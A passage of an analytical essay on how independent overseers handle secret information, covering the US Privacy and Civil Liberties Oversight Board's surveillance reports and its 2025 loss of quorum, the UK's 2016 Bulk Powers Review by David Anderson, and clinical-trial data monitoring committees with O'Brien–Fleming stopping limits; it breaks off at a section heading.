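The other two members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, had been Justice Department officials under President Bush. They found the government's reading of the statute reasonable and opposed ending the programme. They also objected to judging it mainly by past successes, since it might prove useful in a future emergency. But they joined the majority in recommending some immediate limits, such as keeping the records for less time.

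The White House rejected the majority's legal conclusion. Congress did not end bulk collection until June 2015, and by then it had other reasons to act, since the Second Circuit had ruled against the programme and Section 215 was expiring. Still, the new law followed the board's main recommendation. It also provided for outside lawyers in the surveillance court and the release of important opinions, as the board had proposed.

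### Section 702 in 2014 and 2023

In July 2014 the same five members reported on Section 702, and this time they largely agreed. They found that the statute authorised the programme and that its core was constitutional. They warned that some features, including the FBI's searches for Americans' messages, came close to the constitutional limit.

PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), the latest in the series, calls the board's 2014 report the first comprehensive unclassified description of the programme. The agencies had declassified many facts for the 2014 report at the board's request. Readers learned, for example, how the NSA chose its targets and that the FBI did not count its searches for information about Americans.

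The board also credited the programme with a success, concluding that Zazi's plot against the New York subway "might have succeeded" without a tip from monitoring a foreigner's email. Eddington (2026), in *FISA Reauthorization Fearmongering and Disinformation Kicks Into Overdrive*, complains that intelligence officials routinely leave out the "might". He adds that British intelligence had allegedly supplied the email address, so Section 702 may not deserve all the credit.

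One of the 2014 report's reassurances, that Section 702 would be a "relatively poor vehicle to repress domestic dissent", has held up less well. The board reasoned that the government could not use the law to target an American or to monitor all of an American's communications. Those limits still apply to what the NSA may collect. But the FBI could search the collected messages for an American's name, and it later ran improper searches for protesters and political donors. The board's staff repeated the reassurance in 2026 and acknowledged the improper searches, but did not ask whether those searches weakened it.

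The next full report on Section 702, in September 2023, split the board three to two. All five members thought the programme was valuable and that Congress should renew it with changes. But the three Democrats, Sharon Bradford Franklin, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, wanted the surveillance court to approve the FBI's searches for information about Americans. They had seen few cases where such a search had been important. The two Republicans, Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno, thought the searches were far more useful and argued that the proposal would cripple an important part of the programme.

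Outsiders could follow the legal argument, but much of the evidence about the searches' value remained classified. The board also put some of its findings in a classified annex. In April 2024 a proposed warrant requirement failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie.

### The CIA and XKeyscore reports

The board published much less about surveillance under Executive Order 12333, which governs most intelligence collection abroad. It completed two long inquiries into CIA programmes under the order. In February 2022 the CIA released a redacted version of the board's report on one programme, which concerned financial data. For the other, it released only redacted recommendations by the board's staff. The recommendations showed that CIA analysts searching for an American's information saw a reminder that they needed a foreign intelligence purpose, but did not have to write their reason down.

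Senators Wyden and Heinrich had read the secret report on the second programme and pushed for its release. In a letter declassified at the same time, they said that the CIA was collecting data in bulk outside the laws Congress had passed on the subject. Their letter and a list of staff recommendations again alerted the public to a programme, but the kind of data it collected remained secret.

The other important secret report concerned XKeyscore, an NSA tool for searching internet traffic the agency has collected. The board approved it in December 2020, after more than five years of work, and LeBlanc voted against it. In an unclassified statement the following June, he wrote that the report read "more like a book report" than independent oversight. He said the board had not properly examined the NSA's legal justification or its hundreds of compliance incidents in 2019. He also complained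 that his colleagues had made no effort to get the report declassified.

LeBlanc described a document that readers couldn't see, so they couldn't check whether he was fair to his colleagues. But without his statement, the public might have assumed that a careful review by a bipartisan board had found nothing seriously wrong.

The board appears to have kept the secrets it was given. No leak has been publicly traced to it, although its members and staff have had access to some of the government's most sensitive surveillance programmes for more than a decade.

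### What the dissents were worth

Brand and Cook's dissent made the board's factual finding about phone records more believable. They had access to the same secret evidence as the majority, and because they wanted the programme to continue, they had good reason to mention any foiled attack the majority had overlooked. Classification might have prevented them from describing such a case, but they could still have said that one existed. Instead they argued about how to measure the programme's value, which suggests that there was no such case.

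Their dissent added less credibility to the finding on legality. Anyone can read the statute and compare the two arguments, so the public had less need to rely on the members' honesty. The later appeals court rulings are better evidence that the majority was right.

The 2014 dissents also made the board's agreement on Section 702 more informative. Three members had called one surveillance programme illegal in January, so when they called another lawful in July, it was hard to dismiss them as people who would approve anything.

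The 2023 split was less helpful because both sides had seen the same classified examples and disagreed about how much they proved, and the public could not examine them. Because the members divided along party lines, as they had over the phone records, readers could side with the party they already trusted. The disagreement did usefully show that the majority's finding was a matter of judgment. Dissents probably made the board more credible overall, but they strengthened a particular finding only when the dissenters would have liked to refute it and did not.

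### The removals of January 2025

The board soon lost the members who had formed its majority. On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump returned to office, a White House official emailed Felten and LeBlanc telling them to resign within two days or be dismissed, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. Trump had nominated both men in his first term. They refused and lost their seats, and Franklin lost hers too. One seat was already vacant, so Williams became the only member.

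Felten and LeBlanc sued in February, alleging that the dismissals served only to deny the board a quorum and "starve Congress of the information it needs to legislate". In May, Judge Reggie Walton of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for them in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. He described the board as an "independent, nonpartisan" body of experts and reasoned that Congress had implicitly protected its members from dismissal without cause. He ordered the board to treat the two men as though they had never left.

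The government appealed, and on 1 July a three-judge panel suspended Walton's order. The D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) notes that the board's statute does not explicitly restrict the president's power to remove members. Courts have sometimes inferred such a restriction for bodies that decide cases, but this board only analyses and advises, so its lack of power counted against its members' claim to independence. This is a reasonable reading of the precedents, but it gives the least protection to bodies whose value lies entirely in their independence.

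Members of Congress (2025) filed a brief supporting Felten and LeBlanc, and the court scheduled a hearing for 28 October. In early October it took the case off its calendar (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). The judges wanted to wait for the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned the dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency.

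On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down the law that protected FTC commissioners from dismissal without cause. The ruling also overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent behind such protections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president may now dismiss the heads of many other independent agencies at will.

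Felten and LeBlanc have continued their case anyway. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that their lawyer argued before the D.C. Circuit in November. He relied on the changes of 2007, when Congress took the board out of the president's office and deleted the clause under which its members served at the president's pleasure. This is a sensible reading of what Congress intended, since it had little other reason to delete the clause. But after *Slaughter* the two men probably also have to show that Congress had the constitutional power to protect them. No ruling is known.

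Even a complete victory would not restore the quorum. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but Felten's had already expired when Walton ruled, and he could have stayed only until January 2026. That would leave the board with two members, LeBlanc and Williams, and a quorum is three. The president would still have to nominate a third member and the Senate would have to confirm them.

### The staff report of April 2026

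On 2 April 2026, the board's staff published a new report on Section 702, which was due to expire that month. The full board had approved the project in December 2024. In October 2024, it had adopted rules that let staff publish some work when there was no quorum. The report states that no board with a quorum voted on it.

The staff concluded that Section 702 remained one of the country's most valuable intelligence tools and that the 2024 reforms had improved the FBI's compliance. They reported that in 2025, 63% of the articles in the President's Daily Brief, an intelligence summary, included information the NSA had obtained under Section 702, up from 59% the year before. These figures show how widely analysts used the material, but not how often it changed a decision.

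The staff's view of searches for Americans was much closer to Williams's dissent than to the majority view of 2023. They said these searches had significant value and had helped avert a number of threats to life and infrastructure. The evidence may have improved since 2023, but readers had no details to judge by, and the people most likely to challenge the examples had left.

The staff also worried that the fall in searches since 2023 had gone too far. Agents had mentioned paperwork, audit fatigue and fear of punishment for mistakes, and the staff warned that an agent who avoids a justified search may miss a threat. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* calls this emphasis notable for a board that had historically concentrated on misuse. The concern is legitimate, but the FBI's searches had already begun to rise again, from 5,518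 in 2024 to 7,413 in 2025.

However, the report also shows that the FBI's "sensitive" searches, which involve people such as politicians and journalists or groups such as churches, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The executive summary gives those numbers but omits the figures for searches run solely for evidence of a crime. The FBI ran 114 of these in 2024 and 1,081 using Americans' details in 2025, though the 2025 count may include duplicates. The law still permits such searches in a few situations, such as a threat to life or a duty to disclose evidence in a criminal case, and the summary states only that nobody had reported an improper one. That may be correct, but a reader would probably want to know about such a large increase, which the staff did not explain.

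The report appeared 16 days after the surveillance court's still-secret ruling on search filters. It covers the rules the court approved in 2025, so it does not discuss the ruling. It examines the FBI's "participants filter", which agents had used since 2014. Justice Department reviewers raised the problem with the filter in August 2024, almost a year after the full board's last report on Section 702. Nobody could reconstruct how often agents had used the filter, but the staff judged the privacy risk "likely to have been minimal".

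Their reason was that the filter nearly always showed messages the agent had already retrieved. They call its results "entirely co-extensive" with those of the original search, which can't be quite right, because a filter that removed nothing would be useless. They also overlook why the rules single out searches for Americans. An agent with 5,000 of a foreign suspect's messages could in theory read them all and find the 12 that involve an American student, but the filter brings up those 12 at once. This makes the student much more likely to come under scrutiny, even though the agent has gained access to no new messages.

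The staff reported that the Justice Department had accepted that some uses of the filter might have broken the rules on searches for Americans, but had found no specific evidence of this. Their description of the filter is useful and fairly candid, but they were more confident in their conclusion about its risk than they could justify with records missing.

Civil liberties groups dismissed the whole report. Kia Hamadanchy of the ACLU told Nextgov that it was the product of a single member hostile to civil liberties and "should not be taken seriously". Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called it "a BethCLOB report". Wyden claimed that the report told Trump to do more warrantless spying, which exaggerates what the staff wrote. More seriously, he said the 2026 report made no mention of a secret interpretation of Section 702 that affects Americans'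 privacy. The classified annex to the 2023 report had discussed that interpretation.

Eddington, who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the report a "solo publication" and disputes its account of the FBI office that audits searches. The staff wrote that the FBI moved the office into another division in 2025 but that its seven auditors kept the same job. Eddington says Patel disbanded the office and its head retired, most likely against her will. Both accounts could be true, because the auditors could have kept the same tasks but lost the protection of a separate office.

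A spokesperson for the board replied that it was still producing "professional staff reports" under rules that a full board had approved. This is a fair answer to the suggestion that Williams wrote the report herself. The staff received briefings from five agencies and the Justice Department, and persuaded them to declassify additional information. Their broad conclusion about compliance matched what the surveillance court and the Justice Department's inspector general had found in 2025. The report is a useful source of facts, but its judgments deserve less trust than those in the board's earlier reports. Williams, the only remaining board member, had already taken a side, so the staff were in a poor position to contradict her, and there was no other member to publish a dissent.

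Supporters of renewal cited the board anyway. According to Eddington, a booklet that law enforcement and intelligence agencies issued that month listed it among the bodies overseeing Section 702. A busy legislator could read that and assume that five members from two parties were still reviewing the program.

### Europe's reliance on the board

The board's decline also matters in Europe. EU law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately. The EU's highest court struck down two earlier data-transfer arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance. President Biden issued an executive order in October 2022 to address the court's objections. It limited surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate and led to a special court inside the Justice Department to hear Europeans' complaints.

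The order required the attorney general to consult the board when choosing the special court's judges. It also encouraged the board to check that the agencies had rewritten their rules properly and to review the complaints system every year. It did not require these reviews because the board was supposed to be independent of the president. In July 2023 the European Commission decided that American protection was now adequate, and repeatedly cited the board as one of the safeguards. European officials could not read the secret files themselves, so they based their decision partly on the existence of an American overseer that could.

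Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. He argued that the new complaints court was not independent of the American government and that the agencies could still collect data in bulk without prior approval. On 3 September 2025 the General Court rejected his case. It assessed the decision on the facts of July 2023, when the board had all five members. It left it to the Commission to monitor later changes and to suspend or repeal the arrangement if protection weakened. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, in October 2025.

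The General Court did what judges usually do and reviewed the decision on the facts available when officials made it. But this meant that the loss of the board's quorum, the most relevant event since 2023, did not affect the outcome. Three weeks after the ruling, the board, which by then had one member, published its review of the agencies' new rules.

In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, asked the European Commission to examine whether *Slaughter* affects the arrangement. Hunton's *EDPB Calls for Review of EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2026) reports that the letter concerned the FTC, because the Commission had relied on that agency's independence too. The regulators stressed that independent supervisors must both exist and operate effectively. An oversight board without a quorum would struggle to meet that standard. The arrangement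 stays in force until the Commission withdraws it or a court annuls it.

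## The UK's Independent Reviewer and the 2016 review of bulk powers

Britain gives some of this work to a single lawyer, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, who works part-time and has clearance to read secret files and question intelligence officers. Because there is only one Reviewer, the office cannot lose its quorum, as the American board did, but there is also no colleague who might publish a dissent.

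### One lawyer and a duty to publish

The University of Birmingham's *The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation* (2018) traces the reviewer's terms of reference to a statement in Parliament by Lord Elton, a minister, in 1984. Lord Carlile, who took the post in 2001, began with an annual report on one act and took on more work as Parliament passed more terrorism laws. Under section 36 of the Terrorism Act 2006, the reviewer reports on how the main terrorism laws are working. The report goes to the home secretary, who must lay it before Parliament, which makes it public, so a minister cannot lawfully withhold conclusions they dislike.

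Ministers control the appointment, which is for a renewable three-year term. Counsel's advertisement for a very similar post, *Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation* (2026), offered £130,000 a year for two days a week, with an extension "subject to satisfactory appraisals". If the same terms apply to the terrorism post, a reviewer who wants a second term has some reason to avoid annoying the Home Office. A barrister with a private practice can probably take that risk more easily than most officials could.

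David Anderson, a barrister who held the post from 2011 to 2017, thought governments gained from the arrangement. He argued in *The Independent Review of UK Terrorism Law* (Anderson, 2014) that a reviewer's approval was worth having because the reviewer fully understood both the threat and the measures against it, but that the same person's criticism could be "devastating". The approval is informative because the reviewer is free to withhold it, just as the engineer in the dam example may decline to sign.

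### An unredacted report can still leave things out

Anderson preferred to write a single public document with nothing blacked out. His best-known review, *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (August 2016), concerned the intelligence agencies' powers to collect data in bulk. He explained in it that he had submitted the text for fact and security checking. The checkers asked for "relatively minor changes", and nobody pressed him to alter his opinions. He was tempted to add a secret annex for the prime minister and the parliamentary intelligence committee, but decided that it would do little for a public debate whose participants couldn't read it.

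The duty to lay annual reports before Parliament did not cover this review, which the government had specially commissioned. Its terms of reference gave the prime minister the final decision on whether to publish all or part of it. Theresa May had introduced the bill under review and set those terms as home secretary. She was prime minister by the time Anderson finished, so she had the final say on publishing a report about her own bill. She published it unaltered within two weeks.

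A report like this is much easier to read than the Senate's summary on the CIA, but readers can't see where the author left something out. Anderson's previous review, *A Question of Trust*, shows how large an omission can be. When he published it in June 2015, he already knew that MI5, the domestic security service, and GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency, were collecting communications records in bulk. The government had not yet admitted this, so he did not mention it. In 2016 he was more open about the gaps, listing what he could not describe about the same programme, including the exact kinds of data and the kinds of company that supplied it.

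### What the opposition wanted to know

The Investigatory Powers Bill, introduced in March 2016, was meant to replace a confusing set of surveillance laws with one that people could understand. The government published the 47-page "Operational Case for Bulk Powers" to explain why the agencies needed to collect data about large numbers of people who were not suspected of anything. Its examples were short and anonymous, and some were hypothetical. Critics in Parliament could also point to the American board's finding that collecting phone records in bulk had achieved very little.

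The civil liberties group Liberty (2016) attributes the review to campaigning by groups like itself, pressure from the opposition and a recommendation by the parliamentary committee that had examined the draft bill. Andy Burnham, Labour's home affairs spokesman, announced in May that the government had agreed to the review. Anderson promised to finish in time for the House of Lords to use his report in September.

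The government asked the Independent Reviewer whether there was an "operational case" for four bulk powers, meaning roughly whether they helped the agencies do their work. It did not ask whether the powers were proportionate (whether their benefits justified the intrusion into privacy) or whether the bill's safeguards were adequate. But Labour's Keir Starmer had insisted that the review consider whether other investigative methods could have achieved the same results. This made the test much harder for the agencies to meet, since almost any large collection of data will be useful to somebody.

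| Power | What it allows | Who used it in 2016 | Operational case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk interception | Collecting messages as they travel along international links, then filtering them for intelligence | GCHQ | Proven |
| Bulk acquisition | Obtaining records of who contacted whom, when and where, but not what they said | MI5 and GCHQ | Proven |
| Bulk equipment interference | Hacking devices or networks abroad on a large scale | Nobody yet | Distinct, but not yet proven |
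| Bulk personal datasets | Keeping databases about many people, most of them of no interest to the agencies | MI5, GCHQ and MI6 | Proven |

### Sixty cases and 85 officials

Anderson recruited three people. Bob Nowill had been GCHQ's director of technology and engineering until 2005. Gordon Meldrum had used the agencies' intelligence as a senior official at the National Crime Agency. Cathryn McGahey was a barrister who had represented the interests of terrorism suspects in cases that relied on secret evidence, and was used to challenging the government's account of that evidence.

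The highest level of vetting normally took about six months, so Anderson could choose only people who already had it. This made it hard to recruit a technical expert with no ties to the agencies. He defended Nowill's background by arguing that nobody could have challenged GCHQ's engineers without knowing its systems. That is probably true, but it also means the team member best able to judge GCHQ's technical claims was one of its former directors. It helped that McGahey was on the team, and that the team talked to outside critics and put their objections to the agencies.

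The agencies supplied about 60 detailed case studies. The team read intelligence reports written at the time and questioned about 85 officials, including analysts who had worked on the cases. In each case, the team asked whether a less intrusive method would have worked, such as a warrant against a named person, a human source or a request to a phone company. Anderson put the burden of proof on the agencies, even for claims that earlier reviewers had accepted.

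He also asked for internal papers on how useful the powers were, including any that would hurt the agencies' case. The agencies called the request unprecedented but handed over many unredacted documents. One paper reported that hacking had been unsuccessful in a particular area of GCHQ's work. Others described operations that had made targeted computers fail. This was far better evidence than the parliamentary committee had in 2007, when it relied on what the agencies chose to supply about rendition. The team still could not independently confirm that it had received everything.

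Anderson's test of success was fairly generous. Intelligence work usually draws on many sources, so he asked whether a power had made a "significant contribution" to identifying a threat, understanding it or acting on it. The American board had looked for a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation, which is a higher standard.

The larger weakness was that the agencies had chosen most of the examples and kept few records of failure. Anderson wrote that a handful of success stories could not establish a power's overall value. He found that the agencies made little attempt to measure how often bulk interception failed, apparently because they thought its usefulness was obvious. He could therefore show that bulk interception had worked in particular cases and that GCHQ relied on it heavily, but not how often it worked.

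### The reasons for each verdict

The evidence was strongest for bulk interception. Just under half of GCHQ's intelligence reports drew on it. After terrorist attacks in France, analysts used it to sort through about 1,600 leads. In Afghanistan, it helped them locate kidnapped hostages within 72 hours. The content of intercepted messages then showed that the hostages were in immediate danger, which led to their rescue.

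The team asked why GCHQ could not have obtained an ordinary warrant once it knew which phone or email address it wanted. GCHQ answered that many targets were in places where one was impractical, that foreign companies might refuse to help or take too long, and that messages split into packets that travel by different routes. Anderson accepted this and called the power vital, though he thought encryption was slowly making it less valuable outside cyber-defence.

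The main alternative to bulk acquisition was to ask each phone company for the records it held. MI5 presented 25 cases to show that searching one combined database was faster and allowed more complex analysis. Speed mattered in 2007, for example, after the failed bombings in London and the attack on Glasgow airport. In another case, a search quickly showed that the person behind a threat was a known hoaxer. Anderson agreed with MI5 but warned that his conclusion might change if engineers found a way to search the companies' separate databases as though they were one.

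MI5 said it used personal datasets to identify people from fragments of intelligence and to rule people out before intruding on them further. Anderson judged that the case for using these datasets was also proven.

Unlike the other bulk powers, bulk equipment interference had never been used, so the team examined two real operations that GCHQ had carried out in Syria under a narrower hacking power, and some invented scenarios. Anderson concluded that situations could arise in which nothing else would work. He also urged "very considerable caution", because hacking can reach data that the owner never sent to anyone and large operations could do lasting damage to networks and devices.

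The Independent Reviewer's only recommendation was to create a technical advisory panel of independent academics and industry experts. The panel would advise on changing technology and on how the agencies could intrude less on people's privacy. This suited his findings, several of which depended on technology that might soon change.

### What one example told outsiders

In one published example, GCHQ used bulk interception to discover a terrorist suspect's connections. Liberty argued that GCHQ could have found them with a simpler technique called contact chaining, which identifies a known suspect's contacts and then those people's contacts. Eric King, a privacy campaigner, thought the example was too vague for anyone to criticise properly.

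Anderson had seen the full case and published a detail the government had left out. The extremists were switching between means of communication to hide what they were doing. Contact chaining finds more people who use the same means of communication, so it would not have led analysts to the unknown email address that mattered.

This detail lets an outsider see why Liberty's suggestion would probably have failed. Publishing it took one sentence and apparently harmed nobody, which suggests that the government could have published more in the first place. But an outsider still can't check whether the extremists behaved as Anderson described, or whether an informant or a foreign agency might have supplied the address. King's complaint was justified when he made it, and Anderson himself agreed that critics without clearance worked "under a significant disadvantage".

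### The objections and the vote

Liberty cautiously welcomed the review, but had complained in June that the government had set it an impossible task. A Labour MP, Roger Godsiff, asked the Home Office to extend the remit to proportionality. The security minister, John Hayes, replied that this was a matter for Parliament. Anderson, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, took the same position. In a post accompanying his *Bulk Powers Review* (2016), he stressed that he had looked only at the operational case.

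This division of labour is sensible in principle, because a cleared reviewer can establish facts that legislators cannot, and legislators should decide how much privacy to give up for a given benefit. But the intrusion was partly secret too. Anderson could not tell Parliament what kinds of records the agencies acquired in bulk or from which kinds of company, so members had to take a cleared expert's word for the benefits and weigh them against an incomplete account of the intrusion.

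Public accounts of the review also soon left out the limits of its question. Watts (2016), in *UK terror-law watchdog has given a green light to powers*, reported that Anderson had approved the powers, although he had offered no opinion on whether Parliament should grant them. May said the report demonstrated that the bulk powers were crucially important, which glossed over his doubts about equipment interference. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that opposed the powers, was more careful. Its *David Anderson publishes his Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016) called the report the most detailed examination of the powers and quoted Anderson's qualification in full.

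The report's effect on the vote is hard to judge. The Commons had passed the bill in June, with Labour's support, after the government promised the review. The bill became law on 29 November 2016 with all four powers, including the unproven one, and Parliament added the advisory panel. The report probably made it easier for Labour to keep supporting the bill. If Anderson had found no case for one of the powers, the government would have struggled to retain that power.

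### Later rulings and disclosures

The first test came in October 2016, when the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence agencies, ruled on bulk acquisition and bulk personal datasets. It found that both had breached the right to privacy until the government admitted using them in 2015, because the public could not have known what rules applied. Anderson had deliberately left that question to the tribunal, so the ruling does not contradict him. But it does reflect badly on the secrecy that prevented him from mentioning bulk acquisition in *A Question of Trust*, even though he knew about it.

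In May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on bulk interception under the law that the 2016 act replaced. It found three main faults: no independent body approved the warrants, the applications did not specify the categories of search terms, and analysts could use terms linked to a named person without prior internal approval. It also held that the old rules did not adequately protect journalists' material. These were all failures of safeguards, which Anderson's terms of reference had excluded from his review. The 2016 act had already addressed the lack of independent approval by requiring a judge to approve warrants.

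In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states could use bulk interception in principle. That is consistent with Anderson's finding but adds little to it, because the judges had not examined the secret cases and had to depend on people who had. In its account of British oversight, the court describes the reviewer's unrestricted access in 2015.

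In 2019, documents released in a case brought by Liberty showed that MI5 had kept data obtained under warrants on systems without proper controls over who could copy it or when it had to be deleted. The official who oversaw the agencies' use of their powers called MI5's handling of the data "undoubtedly unlawful". In January 2023 the tribunal held that MI5 had been breaking the rules since late 2014, and that successive home secretaries had unlawfully approved warrants because they had not made adequate inquiries into the problem.

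None of this shows that bulk data was less useful than Anderson thought, since an agency can find a terrorist in a database that it should have deleted. But his report repeated an earlier watchdog's praise for the agencies' "strong culture of compliance and of self-reporting when things go wrong", which proved unwarranted for MI5, where the failures were already under way when his team visited in 2016. Anderson also took the agencies' willingness to share awkward papers as a sign of frankness. They may well have been frank about what he asked, but he asked how well the powers worked, and nobody had asked him to audit how MI5 stored the data it obtained.

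GCHQ's managers had told the review team that they did not expect bulk equipment interference to be a large part of the agency's work. In December 2018 the security minister, Ben Wallace, told the parliamentary intelligence committee that GCHQ would need to use it for a higher proportion of its overseas hacking than the government had envisaged. Anderson had attributed the forecast to the managers, and his own call for caution looks better in hindsight. Members of Parliament who were reassured by the forecast had approved a power whose expected use grew within two years.

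### The office in 2026

Anderson left the post in 2017. In January 2023 he began another review for the government, this time of the 2016 act. *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* covers, among other subjects, whether the rules on bulk personal datasets were working. Anderson was an obvious choice because he knew the subject, but a newcomer might have been more willing to question the conclusions of his 2016 review.

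Jonathan Hall, a barrister, was the terrorism reviewer from 2019 until 2026, when Rupert Jones, a former judge, replaced him. Hall's reports show that a reviewer can support a government decision and still criticise the law behind it. In 2025 he defended the ban on Palestine Action, a protest group that had damaged property. In April 2026 he warned that the ban had exposed "real uncertainty" about when property damage alone counts as terrorism, according to The Straits Times' *UK watchdog says counterterrorism law could hit protests, free speech* (2026).

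There is no known recent public dispute over the reviewer's access or redactions. Delay is a more visible problem. The law requires ministers to publish the reviewer's reports, but they can take a long time to reply. Hall's report on 2023 reached Parliament in July 2025, and the government replied that December, as Mahmood (2025) told the Commons in *Terrorism Legislation*. Anderson waited 14 months for a reply to his September 2015 report.

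## How trial monitoring committees keep interim results secret

In many clinical trials, the sponsor (the company or public body responsible for the trial) does not know how well its treatment is working until the end. A data monitoring committee, a small group of outside experts, sees the results while the trial is running and advises the sponsor whether to continue. This differs from the earlier cases, where the intelligence agencies knew their own secrets and could choose how much to show an overseer.

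### Why the sponsor should not look

In a typical trial, a computer assigns patients at random to a new drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors know who got which. Unblinded data are results that show the treatment each group received. Suppose halfway through a trial the drug group has had fewer heart attacks. If this became known, some doctors might stop enrolling patients to spare them the risk of getting the placebo, and patients might drop out to look for the drug elsewhere. The sponsor might favour whichever measure of success looked best so far. Any of this could spoil the comparison, even if everyone meant well.

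But someone has to look at the interim results, because the drug may be hurting people. In a trial with older patients, some will have heart attacks whatever they take, so a doctor who sees one cannot tell whether the drug caused it. Only a comparison between patients who got the drug and those who did not can show that. In 1967 an advisory group to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) proposed formal committees to make this comparison, arguing that people closely involved in a trial could not be fully objective about its early results.

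### The current guidance

The US medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), issued its main guidance on these committees in 2006. In February 2024 it published a draft replacement, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*. The draft was still not final on 31 July 2026, according to *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (2026), a post by Advarra, a company that runs such committees. The FDA's list, *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, includes no final version up to 20 October 2026. The 2006 guidance therefore apparently still applies, but the draft is the best account of the FDA's current thinking.

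Both documents are recommendations. The FDA's regulations require a committee only for certain emergency trials that enrol patients without their consent, although the FDA strongly recommends one whenever patients risk death or serious illness.

Guideline E6(R3) from ICH, an international council of drug regulators and drug companies, sets the general standard for running trials. Its main part took effect in the European Union on 23 July 2025, according to *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*, a page from the EU's medicines regulator, EMA. The guideline is much less detailed than the FDA's draft. It allows sponsors to set up a committee that reviews safety and effectiveness at intervals and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial.

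The NIH may soon ask for more monitoring of the research it funds. CITI Program's *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy* reports that a proposal of 2 November 2026 would require monitoring plans for all NIH-supported clinical research, almost two-thirds of which is not trials.

### From the data to a recommendation

The committee works under a written charter that lists the questions it will answer, the data it will see, when it will meet and what it may recommend. The FDA wants everyone to agree on the charter before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient joins. Agreeing before there are any results prevents anyone from writing the rules to suit them.

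The sponsor usually appoints the members, who are mostly doctors in the relevant field, with at least one statistician. They are paid, but the FDA says they should have no other current financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors. It also advises against appointing people known for strong views about the treatment. ICH asks only for "managed conflicts of interest". The FDA warns against defining independence too strictly, because the researchers who know most about a disease have often worked with the companies that make treatments for it.

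The sponsor appoints the members, which is a weakness because a member who hopes to serve on its next committee, like a British reviewer who wants a second term, has some reason to be agreeable. But the sponsor chooses them before anyone knows the results, so it can't pick people who are likely to excuse a particular piece of bad news.

The committee has its own voting statistician, but a second statistician, who is not a member, combines the patients' results with the list of who received which treatment and prepares the committee's reports. This second statistician should take no part in decisions about the trial's design and ideally works for neither the sponsor nor the committee. But they must know the trial well enough to notice when something looks wrong, and an outsider may take longer to learn it.

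Committee meetings often have an open and a closed session. Sponsor staff, the trial's doctors and FDA officials may attend the open session, which deals with matters such as slow recruitment, late data and patients who drop out. Only the committee and the statistician who prepared the report attend the closed session, where they compare the treatment groups. The committee keeps separate minutes for each session. The FDA treats a comparison as unblinded even if the groups are labeled only A and B, presumably because a reader could guess which group got the drug.

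Afterwards the committee sends the sponsor its recommendation, which can be a single sentence such as "The DMC recommends that the trial continue as designed." If it wants a change, it should give its reasons and the minimum data the sponsor needs to decide. The sponsor can still infer some of the interim results from a recommendation. For example, if the committee recommends lowering the dose, the sponsor can infer that patients are probably having side effects.

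The sponsor makes the final decision and can reject the committee's advice. But if the committee warns of a safety problem, the sponsor must investigate whether it has to report the problem to the FDA. The FDA also asks sponsors to report every committee recommendation that concerns the product's safety.

### Two looks and the O'Brien–Fleming limits

Even if a drug does nothing, chance will usually produce some difference between the groups in a trial. Statisticians measure this difference in standard errors, a unit that reflects how much such results vary by chance. If they analyse the trial only once, at the end, they normally conclude that the drug has an effect when the difference is more than 1.96 standard errors in either direction. About 5% of trials of drugs that do nothing will cross that line, producing a false positive in which the drug wrongly appears to help or harm.

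Suppose the committee applies the same test halfway through and again at the end, and accepts a positive result at either look. About 50 of the 1,000 useless drugs pass halfway and about another 33 pass at the end, so the false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 8.3%. It would be almost 10% if the two looks were independent, but the second includes the data from the first, so they often agree. With five equally spaced looks, the rate is about 14%.

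The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a popular method in 1979 that makes the test much stricter at the start and only slightly stricter at the end. For two equally spaced looks at the data, the limits are about 2.80 and 1.98 standard errors.

| Plan | Limit halfway | Limit at the end | False positives halfway, per 1,000 | Further false positives at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
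| One look | None | 1.96 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Two looks, same test | 1.96 | 1.96 | 50 | 33 | 83 |
| Two looks, O'Brien–Fleming | 2.80 | 1.98 | 5 | 45 | 50 |

The first limit is higher because O'Brien and Fleming's rule requires the drug group's total lead over the placebo group to reach the same size at either look. With half the data, that total normally varies less by chance, and its standard error is smaller by a factor of the square root of two, about 1.41. The same lead therefore amounts to 1.98 × 1.41, or about 2.80, standard errors at the first look. Only half as many patients have contributed to it, so the average benefit per patient has to look twice as large as it would at the end.

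This is sensible because early results tend to swing widely. A drug that would have passed the ordinary test at the end will also nearly always pass at 1.98. Later methods let committees change how often and when they look at the data while keeping the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

### Benefit, harm and futility

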